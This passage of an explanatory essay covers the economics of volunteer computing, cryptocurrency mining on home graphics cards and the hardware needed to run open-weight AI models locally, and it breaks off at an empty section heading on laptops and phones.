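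Modern chips save power when idle by lowering their clock speed and voltage, and BOINC could have used this feature. Power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so a processor running at 70% of its normal clock speed and 80% of its normal voltage uses only about 45% of the power (0.7 × 0.8²). It would do 30% less work, but with less heat and noise and a smaller electricity bill. Anderson liked the idea, but BOINC couldn't put a processor into this state without help from the operating system. He tried to interest Microsoft, since 85% of BOINC's computers ran Windows, but without success.

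Anderson also blames a lack of publicity. "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs," he writes, and he thinks people need to hear about it again every year or so. SETI@home was on national television in 1999 without its founders having to ask. The launch of BOINC for Android phones, which Anderson had hoped would be a huge story, led to only one article, in a financial news outlet.

The pandemic is good evidence that public attention affects how many people lend their computers to science. Folding@home grew enormously between January and April 2020, although computers did not become quieter or cheaper to run. People were thinking about the virus, and they were at home with little else they could do about it. But this also suggests that volunteers need a cause they care about, which publicity alone can't supply.

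Other campaigns did much less. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own versions of BOINC, but none of these led to a significant long-term increase in volunteers, according to Anderson's 2018 paper. Sony had more success for a while, bringing in about 40,000 computers by installing BOINC on its laptops and asking new owners during setup whether they wanted to take part. Toth's students responded about equally well to pitches based on science, competition and community, so better wording probably would not have helped much.

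People had less reason to join because there were few projects. Under BOINC's original rules, each group of scientists had to set up a server, adapt its programs and recruit its own volunteers, with no guarantee that anyone would join. After an initial flurry, only about one new project a year appeared, often in an obscure area of mathematics. Anderson came to see this as a fundamental mistake. In 2017 he launched Science United, where volunteers choose areas of science and the system divides their computers among projects. The number of participating computers kept falling after that, so the old rules can't have been the only problem, though the change may have come too late.

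BOINC was also hard to use. Its first interface looked like a spreadsheet, and volunteers had to type in a project's web address to join it. SETI@home went from about 600,000 volunteers to 300,000 when it moved to BOINC. Folding@home considered using BOINC, but its technical staff thought it far too complicated. Anderson now says that Folding@home is "holding steady" while BOINC declines, and wishes he had worked out why and copied what it did. Volunteers for both put up with the same heat, noise and electricity costs, so the difference must come from something else, such as simpler software or a cause with wider appeal.

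The end of SETI@home in 2020 probably explains much of the recent fall from 700,000 machines to 60,000, though Anderson does not list it among the causes. The project used "several hundred thousand home computers", according to the 2025 paper, and volunteers tend to stick with the projects they know, so most of them may have left when the work ran out. Some owners of fast graphics cards may also have preferred cryptocurrency mining, which made the same noise and heat but paid them.

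Scientists need volunteers less than they once did because other computing has become much cheaper. One petaflop of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic now takes about 14 of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips at peak speed. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $560,000, plus servers and electricity, and would last several years. That is still more than the $100,000 a year that a volunteer project costs, but far less than $42 million. For many research groups, it may be worth paying more to avoid running a public website and checking strangers' results.

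Anderson also offers a more political explanation. He argues that cloud companies, supercomputing centres and chip makers stand to lose money from volunteer computing, while hardly anyone rich or powerful gains from it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google showed little interest when he approached them, but that may be because they had nothing to gain from BOINC rather than because they saw it as a threat.

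Universities behaved in much the same way, even though they owned plenty of idle machines like the ones Huang and colleagues measured. Anderson suggested that they connect the PCs in their computer labs to BOINC and give the capacity to their own researchers. Only the University of Westminster did so, and only briefly. He found that university IT departments generally turn down anything that carries some risk and brings no clear reward. A household deciding whether to lend its computer faces a similar choice.

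### Attempts to sell home computing time

Payment might have persuaded people whom goodwill did not. Several companies tried to buy people's spare computing power and resell it to customers. Anderson worked with or knew many of them.

United Devices hired David Anderson in 2000 to build a commercial system, but he left after about a year and started BOINC. The company then sued him over alleged trade secrets and soon dropped the case. United Devices' software ran IBM's World Community Grid, a volunteer project for medical and other research, until IBM switched to BOINC.

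Anderson estimates that an ordinary computer's time is worth a dollar or two per month. Few people would lend their computers for that, so Charity Engine gave them lottery tickets instead. A computer earned one ticket for each hour of processing, and occasionally one owner won a large prize. The company recruited people by bundling its software with computer games.

Others offered digital money. Gridcoin is a cryptocurrency that rewards people for the BOINC credit they earn, so it can pay volunteers without needing a customer for the computing. Anbince, a Chinese start-up, planned to put BOINC on a billion computers, create a currency and sell services like Amazon's. It failed to find investors, but it gave Anderson enough to cover his salary for a couple of years. Boid, another cryptocurrency venture, seems to have failed. An employee of the games company Blizzard proposed giving players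 in-game tokens for lending their computers, which might have reached many people with fast graphics cards, but someone at the company always vetoed it.

These businesses had trouble finding buyers because companies don't want to send private data to strangers' homes. Ankr tried to solve this with a feature of modern processors that hides a program's data from the computer's owner. Anderson says the feature was extremely complex and worked with only a small amount of memory, and that Ankr moved on to something else.

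Price was an obstacle too. A buyer who needs to trust the results may have to pay to run some jobs twice, and can't be sure when a job will finish, so home computing has to be much cheaper than a data centre to be worth buying. That leaves little for the owner. If lending a processor adds 30 watts around the clock, the electricity costs about $3.70 a month at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the dollar or two the computing brings in.

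## What happened when cryptocurrency mining paid people to use their hardware?

Cryptocurrency mining paid people to run their graphics cards, and it attracted far more hardware than volunteer computing did. By September 2022, miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, were running the equivalent of about 14 million mid-range cards, roughly twenty times the number of devices lent to BOINC in 2018. But most of this computing power came from machines set up for mining, not from idle home computers. Within six months after Ethereum stopped paying miners, most of it was no longer used for mining.

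### How mining works

A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank in charge. Many computers keep copies of its ledger, the record of who has paid whom, and they need a way to agree on what to add next. Proof-of-work mining settles this with a guessing contest:

1. A miner's computer gathers recent payments into a batch, called a block.
2. It adds an arbitrary number to the block and puts the whole thing through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without doing it.
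3. If the result is below a target, the miner wins. If not, the computer changes the number and tries again.
4. The winner sends the block to the other computers, which can check it with very little work. The winner's reward is a fixed number of new coins, plus fees from the people making the payments.
5. The network makes the target harder or easier to hit so that blocks keep arriving at a steady rate.

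The guesses have no use outside the contest, but they protect the ledger because anyone who wanted to rewrite it would have to guess faster than everyone else combined.

A miner's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually measured in millions (MH/s) for one graphics card and trillions (TH/s) for a whole network. Ethereum produced about one block every 13 seconds (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*), but a typical card mining alone in May 2021 would have won a block only about once every four years. Most miners therefore joined pools, which share winnings according to each member's hash rate.

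### What one card earned

The owner's sum is:

daily profit = (own hash rate / network hash rate) × coins issued per day × coin price − electricity cost

NVIDIA's RTX 3070, for example, launched at $499 in 2020. In November 2021 it made up 17% of the NVIDIA cards running HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) gives the card's hash rate as 61.79 MH/s. The whole Ethereum network's hash rate was 643 TH/s on 20 May 2021, according to McDonald. Ethereum issued two coins per block, about 13,300 a day, and a coin was worth about $2,700 soon afterwards, according to Peddie in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*.

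For electricity, Harper and Vera (2022), in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*, put the average at 2.55 joules per million guesses, which comes to 158 watts for this card. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American households paid at the time, that costs 57 cents a day. The profit was therefore:

(61.79 million / 643 trillion) × 13,300 × $2,700 − $0.57 = $2.88 a day

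By 6 September 2022, the network had grown to 874 TH/s. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) puts miners' total income at about $20 million a day, which works out at about $1,500 per coin.

| RTX 3070 | 20 May 2021 | Same day, with twice the miners | 6 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network hash rate | 643 TH/s | 1,286 TH/s | 874 TH/s |
| Coin price | $2,700 | $2,700 | $1,500 |
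| Daily income | $3.45 | $1.73 | $1.41 |
| Daily electricity | $0.57 | $0.57 | $0.57 |
| Daily profit | $2.88 | $1.16 | $0.84 |

The 2021 figure is probably too low because it leaves out fees. K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022) reports that miners earned $18 billion in 2021, or $49 million a day, while the coins counted in the 2021 figure are worth only $36 million a day. Wilson gives a much higher income for the RTX 3070, $7.42 on 2 September 2021. But the same table gives only $5.55 for the RTX 3060 Ti, which has nearly the same hash rate, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

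The middle column shows why miners reduce one another's profits. The network issues the same number of coins however many people are mining. If the hash rate doubles, each card earns half as many coins but uses the same amount of electricity, so its profit falls by 60%. Volunteer computing doesn't have this problem, because twice as many computers do about twice as much scientific work.

While mining is profitable, people have a reason to add graphics cards, and each new card lowers everyone else's income. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) gives Ethereum's peak hash rate, reached in 2022, as about 1,070 TH/s, while CoinShares' *Beyond Bitcoin* gives 1,240 TH/s. Both figures are at least two-thirds higher than the hash rate in May 2021.

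Miners who pay the most for electricity are the first to lose money. Peddie cites a price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, where many large mining operations had set up. At that price, the RTX 3070 costs 15 cents a day to run instead of 57.

### How Bitcoin mining left the home

When Bitcoin started in 2009, people could mine it with an ordinary CPU. Software for mining on GPUs became public in October 2010, according to The Next Web (2018), and running it on a single card took little technical skill. GPUs mined much faster than CPUs because they can make many guesses at once.

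From about June 2011, some miners used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. CoinDesk (2020) reports an estimate that they were twice as fast as the best GPUs, though harder to set up. They also used less electricity.

Companies then designed chips that could only mine, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* describes a reconfigurable mining machine that cost $2,000 in January 2013. A month later, the company Avalon released an ASIC miner that was 60 times as powerful and cost less.

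A home miner whose graphics card earned $3 a day would earn only 5 cents if the other miners switched to machines 60 times as fast, because the card's share of the coins would fall to a sixtieth of what it was. The card would still use as much electricity as before. The University of New Mexico's *Bitcoin Mining* lecture slides estimate that 100 good graphics cards would need about 173 years to find one block. Joining a pool would make the income steadier but no larger on average.

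A household could still buy an ASIC, but that was a business investment. Home miners had started out on computers they already owned and used for other things, whereas an ASIC is worthless once it can't mine at a profit. According to *JaxNet* (2020), a design for a new cryptocurrency, a new model costs most in its first few weeks on sale, and then its price drops sharply until newer, more efficient machines make it unprofitable. This favours companies that can get new machines early and run them on cheap electricity.

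### Why Ethereum stayed on graphics cards

Ethereum, which launched in 2015, used a mining contest that was hard to speed up with special chips. For each guess, a computer had to read 64 scattered pieces of data, about 8 kilobytes in all, from a file of several gigabytes, so memory speed mattered more than arithmetic speed. An RTX 3070 graphics card can read 448 gigabytes a second, enough for about 55 million guesses. Miners got nearly 62 million by running the memory faster than standard.

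An ASIC designer can leave out the parts of a GPU that mining doesn't need, but still has to pay for fast memory. In Harper and Vera's figures, an ASIC for this kind of mining used 1.57 joules per million guesses, only 38% less than the average machine. The EU Blockchain Observatory's *Ethereum Merge Trend Report* (2023) cites an estimate that ASICs supplied about 10% of Ethereum's computing power.

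Ethereum's developers had long planned to end mining, which gave chip makers another reason to hold back. According to DSHR's Blog, the manufacturer Bitmain launched its E9 Ethereum miner in July 2022. Two months later, on 15 September, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which people deposit coins for the right to add blocks and can lose some of them if they cheat. The switch, known as the Merge, ended Ethereum's payments to miners and cut its electricity use by more than 99%.

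### How many cards did miners buy?

No manufacturer published a full count of the graphics cards miners bought. US regulators fined NVIDIA $5.5 million in 2022 for failing to tell investors how much mining had added to its gaming sales during an earlier boom. TechPowerUp reported an estimate from the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research that miners bought 3 million cards, worth $776 million, during that boom.

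Estimates for the boom of 2020 to 2022 are much larger. Bitpro, a dealer in used graphics cards, estimated that miners spent $15 billion on cards. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by $1,056, the average price of a desktop graphics card in 2021, to estimate that miners bought 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022.

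The hash rate gives a similar number, but it is not a fully independent check, because Bitpro's chief executive told The Block that he based his estimate of the value of miners' cards on the hash rate. On 6 September 2022 the hash rate was equivalent to 14.1 million RTX 3070s (874 trillion hashes per second / 61.79 million per card). A mining tracker quoted by DSHR's Blog implies about 14.6 million.

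The hash rate also reflects all the cards in use, including those bought before the boom. HiveOS reported in November 2021 that a third of its AMD cards were Radeon RX 580s, a 2017 model that makes about half as many guesses per second as an RTX 3070. Some miners must have owned cards like these for years.

The average price is uncertain too. Peddie, who runs Jon Peddie Research, estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards for $500 million in the first quarter of 2021, or $714 each. At that price, $15 billion would have bought 21 million cards. But 700,000 cards a quarter comes to only 4.2 million over the six quarters that Tom's Hardware considered. That total is almost certainly too low, because the network added the equivalent of about 7 million RTX 3070s from May 2021 to the peak in 2022, and ASICs can account for only some of that growth. The true number is probably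 closer to 14 million than to 4 million.

Estimates of miners' share of the GPU market run from 6% to 30%, mainly because they divide different things:

| Estimate | Miners' hardware | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 14.2 million cards | Desktop cards and laptop GPUs, October 2020 to March 2022 | 10% |
| Same figures, desktop only | 14.2 million cards | 73.55 million desktop cards, same period | 19% |
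| Peddie | 700,000 cards | Apparently only high-end and midrange cards, early 2021 | 25% |
| Same number, all desktop cards | 700,000 cards | 11.8 million desktop cards, early 2021 | 6% |
| Luxor | $7.19 billion of cards held in 2022 | $23.9 billion of GPU sales in 2021 | 30% |

The 11.8 million figure comes from the same firm's report, *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021* (Dow, 2021). Peddie counts any graphics cards sold above the usual ratio of cards to new PCs as sales to miners. In 2021, this method would also count cards that gamers bought for old PCs and cards that speculators bought to resell.

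The 30% comes from the mining company Luxor, as reported in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022). It is the least useful of these shares because it divides the value of everything miners owned, including older cards, by a single year's sales. Jon Peddie Research valued 2021 sales of desktop cards alone at $51.8 billion, which would lower the share to 14%.

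The best estimate of miners' share of desktop cards is therefore roughly 19%. Gamers who couldn't find a card in the shops thought the share was far higher, and it may have been for the cards they wanted, because miners had little use for the cheapest models. If half of the 73.55 million cards were too slow to be worth mining with, miners took 39% of the rest.

Payment attracted computing power on the scale that Anderson had hoped to get from volunteers. If miners had 14.2 million RTX 3070s, their combined peak speed would be about 290 exaflops, within the 180 to 360 exaflops he thought volunteers could supply. The real figure was probably lower, because older cards had less arithmetic speed for the same hash rate.

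### Idle cards and mining machines

Mining in spare hours was a good deal for someone who already had a suitable card. In May 2021, an RTX 3070 that mined for 18 hours a day would have earned its owner about $65 a month after electricity, compared with the dollar or two that Anderson thought an ordinary computer's time was worth.

Someone who bought the card to mine also had to earn back its price. New RTX 3070s resold for an average of $1,103 in the summer of 2021, more than twice the launch price. Mining around the clock at May's profit would have taken 383 days to cover that, but profits fell before then. Tom's Hardware describes a man who spent $30,000 on mining equipment in mid-2021 and had earned only about $5,000 in cryptocurrency a year later.

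In McDonald's data on Nanopool, a large mining pool, computers with a hash rate below 100 MH/s, which usually means a single card, made up 31% of the machines but only 3% of the hash rate. Computers above 350 MH/s supplied 74% of the hash rate. A typical one had about six graphics cards, so it was probably used only for mining.

If Nanopool was typical, single-card machines supplied about 26 TH/s of Ethereum's 874 TH/s. At 50 MH/s each, that is about half a million cards, no more than the number of devices volunteers were lending to BOINC in 2018. This estimate may be too low, because some gamers sold their hash rate through services that would not appear in Nanopool's figures as single computers. But payment seems mainly to have led people to buy more hardware, rather than to use their existing hardware when it would have been idle.

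The Block reports that small-scale and individual miners made up most of Ethereum's network. That fits McDonald's data if many of them had one or two mining machines in a garage or spare room. So households could still mine Ethereum, but mining had become more of a small business than a use for spare capacity.

### Coin prices and card prices

Miners' demand should tie the price of graphics cards to the price of the coin, since a card is worth more to miners when the coins it earns are worth more. Wilson argues that this applies only to the cards that offer the most hash rate for the money, because gamers and video editors will outbid miners for the rest.

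To test this, Wilson collected daily prices for four new NVIDIA cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021. When Ethereum's price rose 1% in a day, the RTX 3080's price rose by 0.22% on average and the RTX 3060 Ti's by 0.19%. These were the two cheapest cards per unit of hash rate. The prices of the RTX 3070 and RTX 3090 had no statistically significant link to Ethereum's price.

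The study provides stronger evidence of a link between the coin's price and card prices than of differences between cards. Changes in the coin's price explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price, and the estimates are so imprecise that the gaps between cards could be due to chance. When Wilson extended the data to December 2021, the effect on the RTX 3080 fell to 0.15%, and the effect on the RTX 3060 Ti was no longer statistically significant. Wilson suggests that miners cared less about the coin's current price as the end of mining approached.

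A daily comparison can also miss slower changes. Harper found that miners' income per unit of hash rate fell 47% from May to June 2021, and that the RTX 3070's price fell by about a quarter over June and July. From August 2021 to August 2022, the prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 dropped by about 60%. Mining can't explain all of this, because the chip shortage was easing and NVIDIA was about to release a new generation of cards.

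NVIDIA tried to keep the gaming and mining markets apart. It slowed down mining on many of its gaming cards. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) recounts that NVIDIA also launched a line of mining cards in February 2021 that had no socket for a screen. McDonald estimates from NVIDIA's reported sales of $526 million that these mining cards supplied only about 28 TH/s, or 3% of the network's hash rate in September 2022.

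### What happened to the cards

When the payments ended, people stopped mining with their hardware almost as quickly as they had started. After the Merge, miners could move their cards to smaller cryptocurrencies, but Ethereum had provided about 95% of all GPU mining income. Harper and Vera calculated beforehand that the other coins could absorb only 16% of Ethereum's hash rate before the average miner stopped making money, even with electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

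This forecast was close. Kiffer and colleagues tracked the main alternatives and found that at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate moved to other coins on the day of the Merge. By March 2023 that share had fallen to 12%. Income per guess had fallen by 87.7%, so an RTX 3070 that had earned $1.41 a day would earn 17 cents. A household paying 57 cents a day for electricity would lose 40 cents a day, while a miner in Inner Mongolia paying 15 cents would roughly break even.

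Some people kept mining at a loss. Kiffer and colleagues found miners on discussion forums who were betting their coins would rise in value, using the heat from their cards at home, or continuing out of conviction. One hobbyist told The Block that he would sell his cards later, preferably when demand for mining hardware picked up again.

Other miners had already sold their cards. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that many cards had halved in price since the start of the year, partly because miners had stopped buying and were selling their old ones. In *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, Cao interviewed a Shanghai shopkeeper who remembered mining companies buying every card in the shop with cash. The price of an RTX 3080 there fell from 8,000 yuan to 5,000 in three months. Gamers who had waited could buy one at a reasonable price, so much of the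 hardware that mining paid for probably ended up in home computers.

Large companies had more options because they also owned buildings and had contracts for cheap power. Two of them, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched some of their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, though both reported heavy losses at the time. Bitcoin specialists have since made similar shifts. Core Scientific, one of the largest, plans to stop mining by the end of 2026 and already gets 92% of its revenue from hosting other companies' computers (Chowdhary, 2026, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*).

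### Mining with graphics cards in 2026

GPU mining came back on a smaller scale in May 2026 with a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Miners compete by doing matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, and Pearl's promoters say that miners can run AI and earn coins at the same time. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates that the network had the equivalent of about 320,000 GPUs. About 96% of a sample of 8,012 machines had hash rates typical of consumer cards.

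Basu found no sign that the most widely used mining program did any AI work. The program appeared to multiply random numbers. The network accepts these results because it checks only that the multiplication is correct. Running a real AI model as well would slow mining by an estimated 10% to 30%, so miners have a financial reason not to do it.

The new miners competed with people who wanted GPUs for other work. On the rental site Vast.ai, the share of cheaper GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose 38% in two weeks. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which few people used to mine Pearl, rose 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points of the increase for cheaper GPUs to mining.

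Profits soon shrank, as they had with Ethereum. When the coin peaked at $1.70 on 28 May, mining on rented cards earned two to three times what it cost. Within weeks the coin was worth 76 cents, and Basu estimated that the whole network was earning $1.63 million a day against costs of $1.54 million. Actual profits may have been even lower, because in one of Basu's tests, $5.70 worth of rented computing earned only 95 cents in coins.

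## Which AI systems can a consumer's machine run now?

The top gaming card of late 2026 can run a language model with 30 to 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models of that size trailed the world's best by 6 to 12 months. Desktops with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold larger models, but many of these models run slowly on them. Most people own neither. An ordinary laptop or gaming PC can hold a model of roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters, which can answer many short questions but is much weaker at long tasks.

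Local AI means running a model on one's own machine. It depends on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of their best models, so nobody can run those at home, whatever hardware they own.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters alone take up

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

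because a byte has 8 bits. Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs 64 gigabytes, twice what an RTX 5090 has. At 8 bits it needs 32 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it needs 16.

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. If the allowed values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.337 becomes 0.3. The rounding errors are tolerable because the model adds up thousands of products at a time, and many of the errors cancel out. The software also divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale, so an unusually large parameter makes the rounding coarser only within its group.

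Those scales take up space too, so Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models instead of 0.5. It warns that more extreme quantisation tends to reduce output quality significantly. Some 4-bit models take more than 0.54 bytes per parameter. At 0.5 bytes per parameter, Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open would take 408 gigabytes, but it takes about 493 according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. That is about 0.6 bytes (4.8 bits) per parameter, probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits.

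The machine also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 32,768 tokens come to about 25,000 English words. For each token so far, the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to work them out again every time it adds another. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Epoch AI's assumptions, converted to ordinary gigabytes, give these totals for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits:

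| Use of memory | With 8,000 tokens of text | With 20,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.3 GB | 17.3 GB |
| KV cache | 7.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Other software needs | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Total | 26.5 GB | 35.5 GB |

The model fits on a 32-gigabyte card with the shorter text but not with the longer one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, so that length is not extreme. Engineers can shrink the cache, and many newer models need less of it. Epoch AI estimates that, with 8,000 tokens of text, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card and 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte one.

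Accounts differ on which models fit near these limits. AMD recommends more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. Ahmad Osman, who runs a company that helps people set up local AI, describes running earlier Qwen models of the same size on a 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 (Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*). Both can be right, because someone with less memory can still run the model on shorter texts.

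### How fast it can write

Because an ordinary model reads all its parameters for every token it writes, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling for one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, trades memory bandwidth for capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, it has as many arithmetic units as the RTX 5070, a gaming card. But the Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 273 gigabytes a second, while the RTX 5070 reads its 12 gigabytes at 672. A 4-bit model with 14 billion parameters takes up 7 gigabytes, so the RTX 5070 can run it at up to 96 tokens per second (672/7) and the Spark at up to 39 (273/7). A 4-bit model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which is too much for the RTX 5070, but the Spark can run it at up to 17 tokens per second (273/16).

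Seventeen tokens a second is faster than most people read, so it is fast enough for a chat. It is slow for a reasoning model, which would take about 20 minutes to write 20,000 tokens.

Real speeds are lower than the ceiling. The hardware reviewers at StorageReview tested Qwen3.8 27B at about 4 bits on several small computers, and Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares the results. The ceilings below assume the model takes up 14.6 gigabytes (27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each).

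| Computer | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | One request (tokens/s) | Eight requests together (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair V20C, with an Intel graphics card | 608 | 42 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| ASUS GR1X, with NVIDIA's RTX Spark chip | 300 | 21 | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| Dell, with the DGX Spark's chip | 273 | 19 | 11.0 | 35.3 |

When handling one request, the three machines reached 47% to 64% of their ceilings. They fell short partly because they had to read the KV cache as well as the parameters. The machines also ran different operating systems and GPU software, and not every review gave the length of the text, so small differences between their results mean little.

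The last column is higher because the computer can read the parameters once and use them for all eight requests. The ASUS machine's total output triples, though each request gets only 5 tokens per second. Processing requests together helps a household only if it has several tasks to run at once, whereas a data centre always has requests from many users to combine.

A single user can also exceed the ceiling with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If several guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens for one reading of its parameters. OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark* reports 48 tokens per second with this method, on a machine whose ordinary ceiling for that model is about 19. AMD advertises up to 24.5 tokens per second on a chip whose ceiling is about 18, so it probably used a similar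 method. The gain is larger for predictable code than for unusual sentences, which are harder to guess.

Arithmetic speed matters more while the model processes a prompt than while it generates the answer, so some advertising is easy to misread. Apple (2026) claims that its M5 Ultra chip processes prompts up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, but memory bandwidth rose by only 50%. An owner who upgrades should wait much less for an answer to begin, but the answer should then appear at most about 1.5 times as fast.

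### Models that use only some of their parameters

Both formulas above assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It still needs memory for all its parameters, because the next token may go to different experts. But it reads far fewer parameters at each step, so it generates text faster than a dense model of the same size.

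Osman compares two Qwen models that show how large the difference can be. One has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, while the other is dense and uses all of its 27 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model needs about 199 gigabytes of memory but reads only 8.5 gigabytes per token. The smaller one needs 13.5 gigabytes and reads all of it for each token. On a machine that can hold both, the larger model's maximum speed is therefore 1.6 times the smaller one's.

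Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look* measured this effect on the DGX Spark and on AMD's rival desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo. A dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen model generated about 11 tokens per second on both. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model with more than four times as many parameters, generated 38.5 tokens per second on the DGX Spark and 43.3 on the Halo. GPT-OSS 120B takes up about 60 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so it fits easily on either desktop but not on any gaming card. Dense models of similar size run slowly on these machines. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Spark “AI Supercomputer” Versus AMD Strix Halo Mini PCs* reports a computer maker's tests in which a dense model with 70 billion parameters generated fewer than 5 tokens per second.

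A model with more parameters doesn't always give better answers. Osman says the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the 397-billion-parameter one released two or three months earlier. The developer's results put the smaller model ahead on some coding tests but behind on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### What was on sale in late 2026

The table compares machines that someone might buy for local AI. Prices are in US dollars, and the last column gives the upper limit on speed for a dense 27-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits, without speculative decoding.

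| Hardware | Price | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 graphics card | $549 at launch in 2025 | 12 GB | 672 | Does not fit |
| RTX 5090 graphics card | From $6,599 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 123 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Max | From $2,499 | 36 to 128 GB | Up to 614 | 42 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | From $5,499 | 96 to 512 GB | 1,200 | 82 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo desktop | $3,999 | 128 GB | 256 | 18 |
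| NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop | $4,699 | 128 GB | 273 | 19 |
| RTX Spark laptops | $2,599 to about $6,000 | Up to 128 GB | 300 | 21 |

The RTX 5090 is the fastest of these for any model that fits in its memory, with a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second in NVIDIA's specifications. But buyers also need a PC to put it in, and in mid-November 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg was $6,599, more than three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards in general cost 35% more than three months earlier.

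All the other computers in the table have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share. The 128-gigabyte desktops use the kind of memory found in laptops, which is slower than a graphics card's but costs less per gigabyte. A DGX Spark costs $37 per gigabyte of memory for the whole computer, while an RTX 5090 costs $206 per gigabyte for the card alone. StorageReview puts the Halo's limit at models of about 200 billion parameters, which would take up 100 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

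NVIDIA's RTX Spark puts a version of the DGX Spark's chip into Windows laptops and small desktops. The laptops went on sale in October from $2,599 (Chiappetta, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*). Versions with 128 gigabytes of memory cost much more, and *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) gives a top price of $6,000. For someone who needs a powerful laptop anyway, the extra cost of local AI is only part of that price.

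Apple's desktops combine large memory with high bandwidth. Thurrott's *Apple’s Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max* lists the $2,499 Mac Studio with 36 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The table's speed ceiling of 42 tokens a second is based on a bandwidth of 614 gigabytes a second, the most any M5 Max offers, so the ceiling for this machine may be lower. The M5 Ultra has two-thirds of the RTX 5090's bandwidth and at least three times its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* called that bandwidth excellent for local models, but the machine it tested, with 256 gigabytes of memory, cost $12,299.

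The top consumer machines cost more than most households would pay for a computer. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory starts at $22,299. It could hold GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, which takes up about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Because GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, the machine could generate at most about 60 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open doesn't fit on this machine once working memory is included. Meta's instructions specify two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each, which cost at least $44,598, or four with 256 gigabytes each, which cost about $43,200.

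### Ordinary laptops and phones

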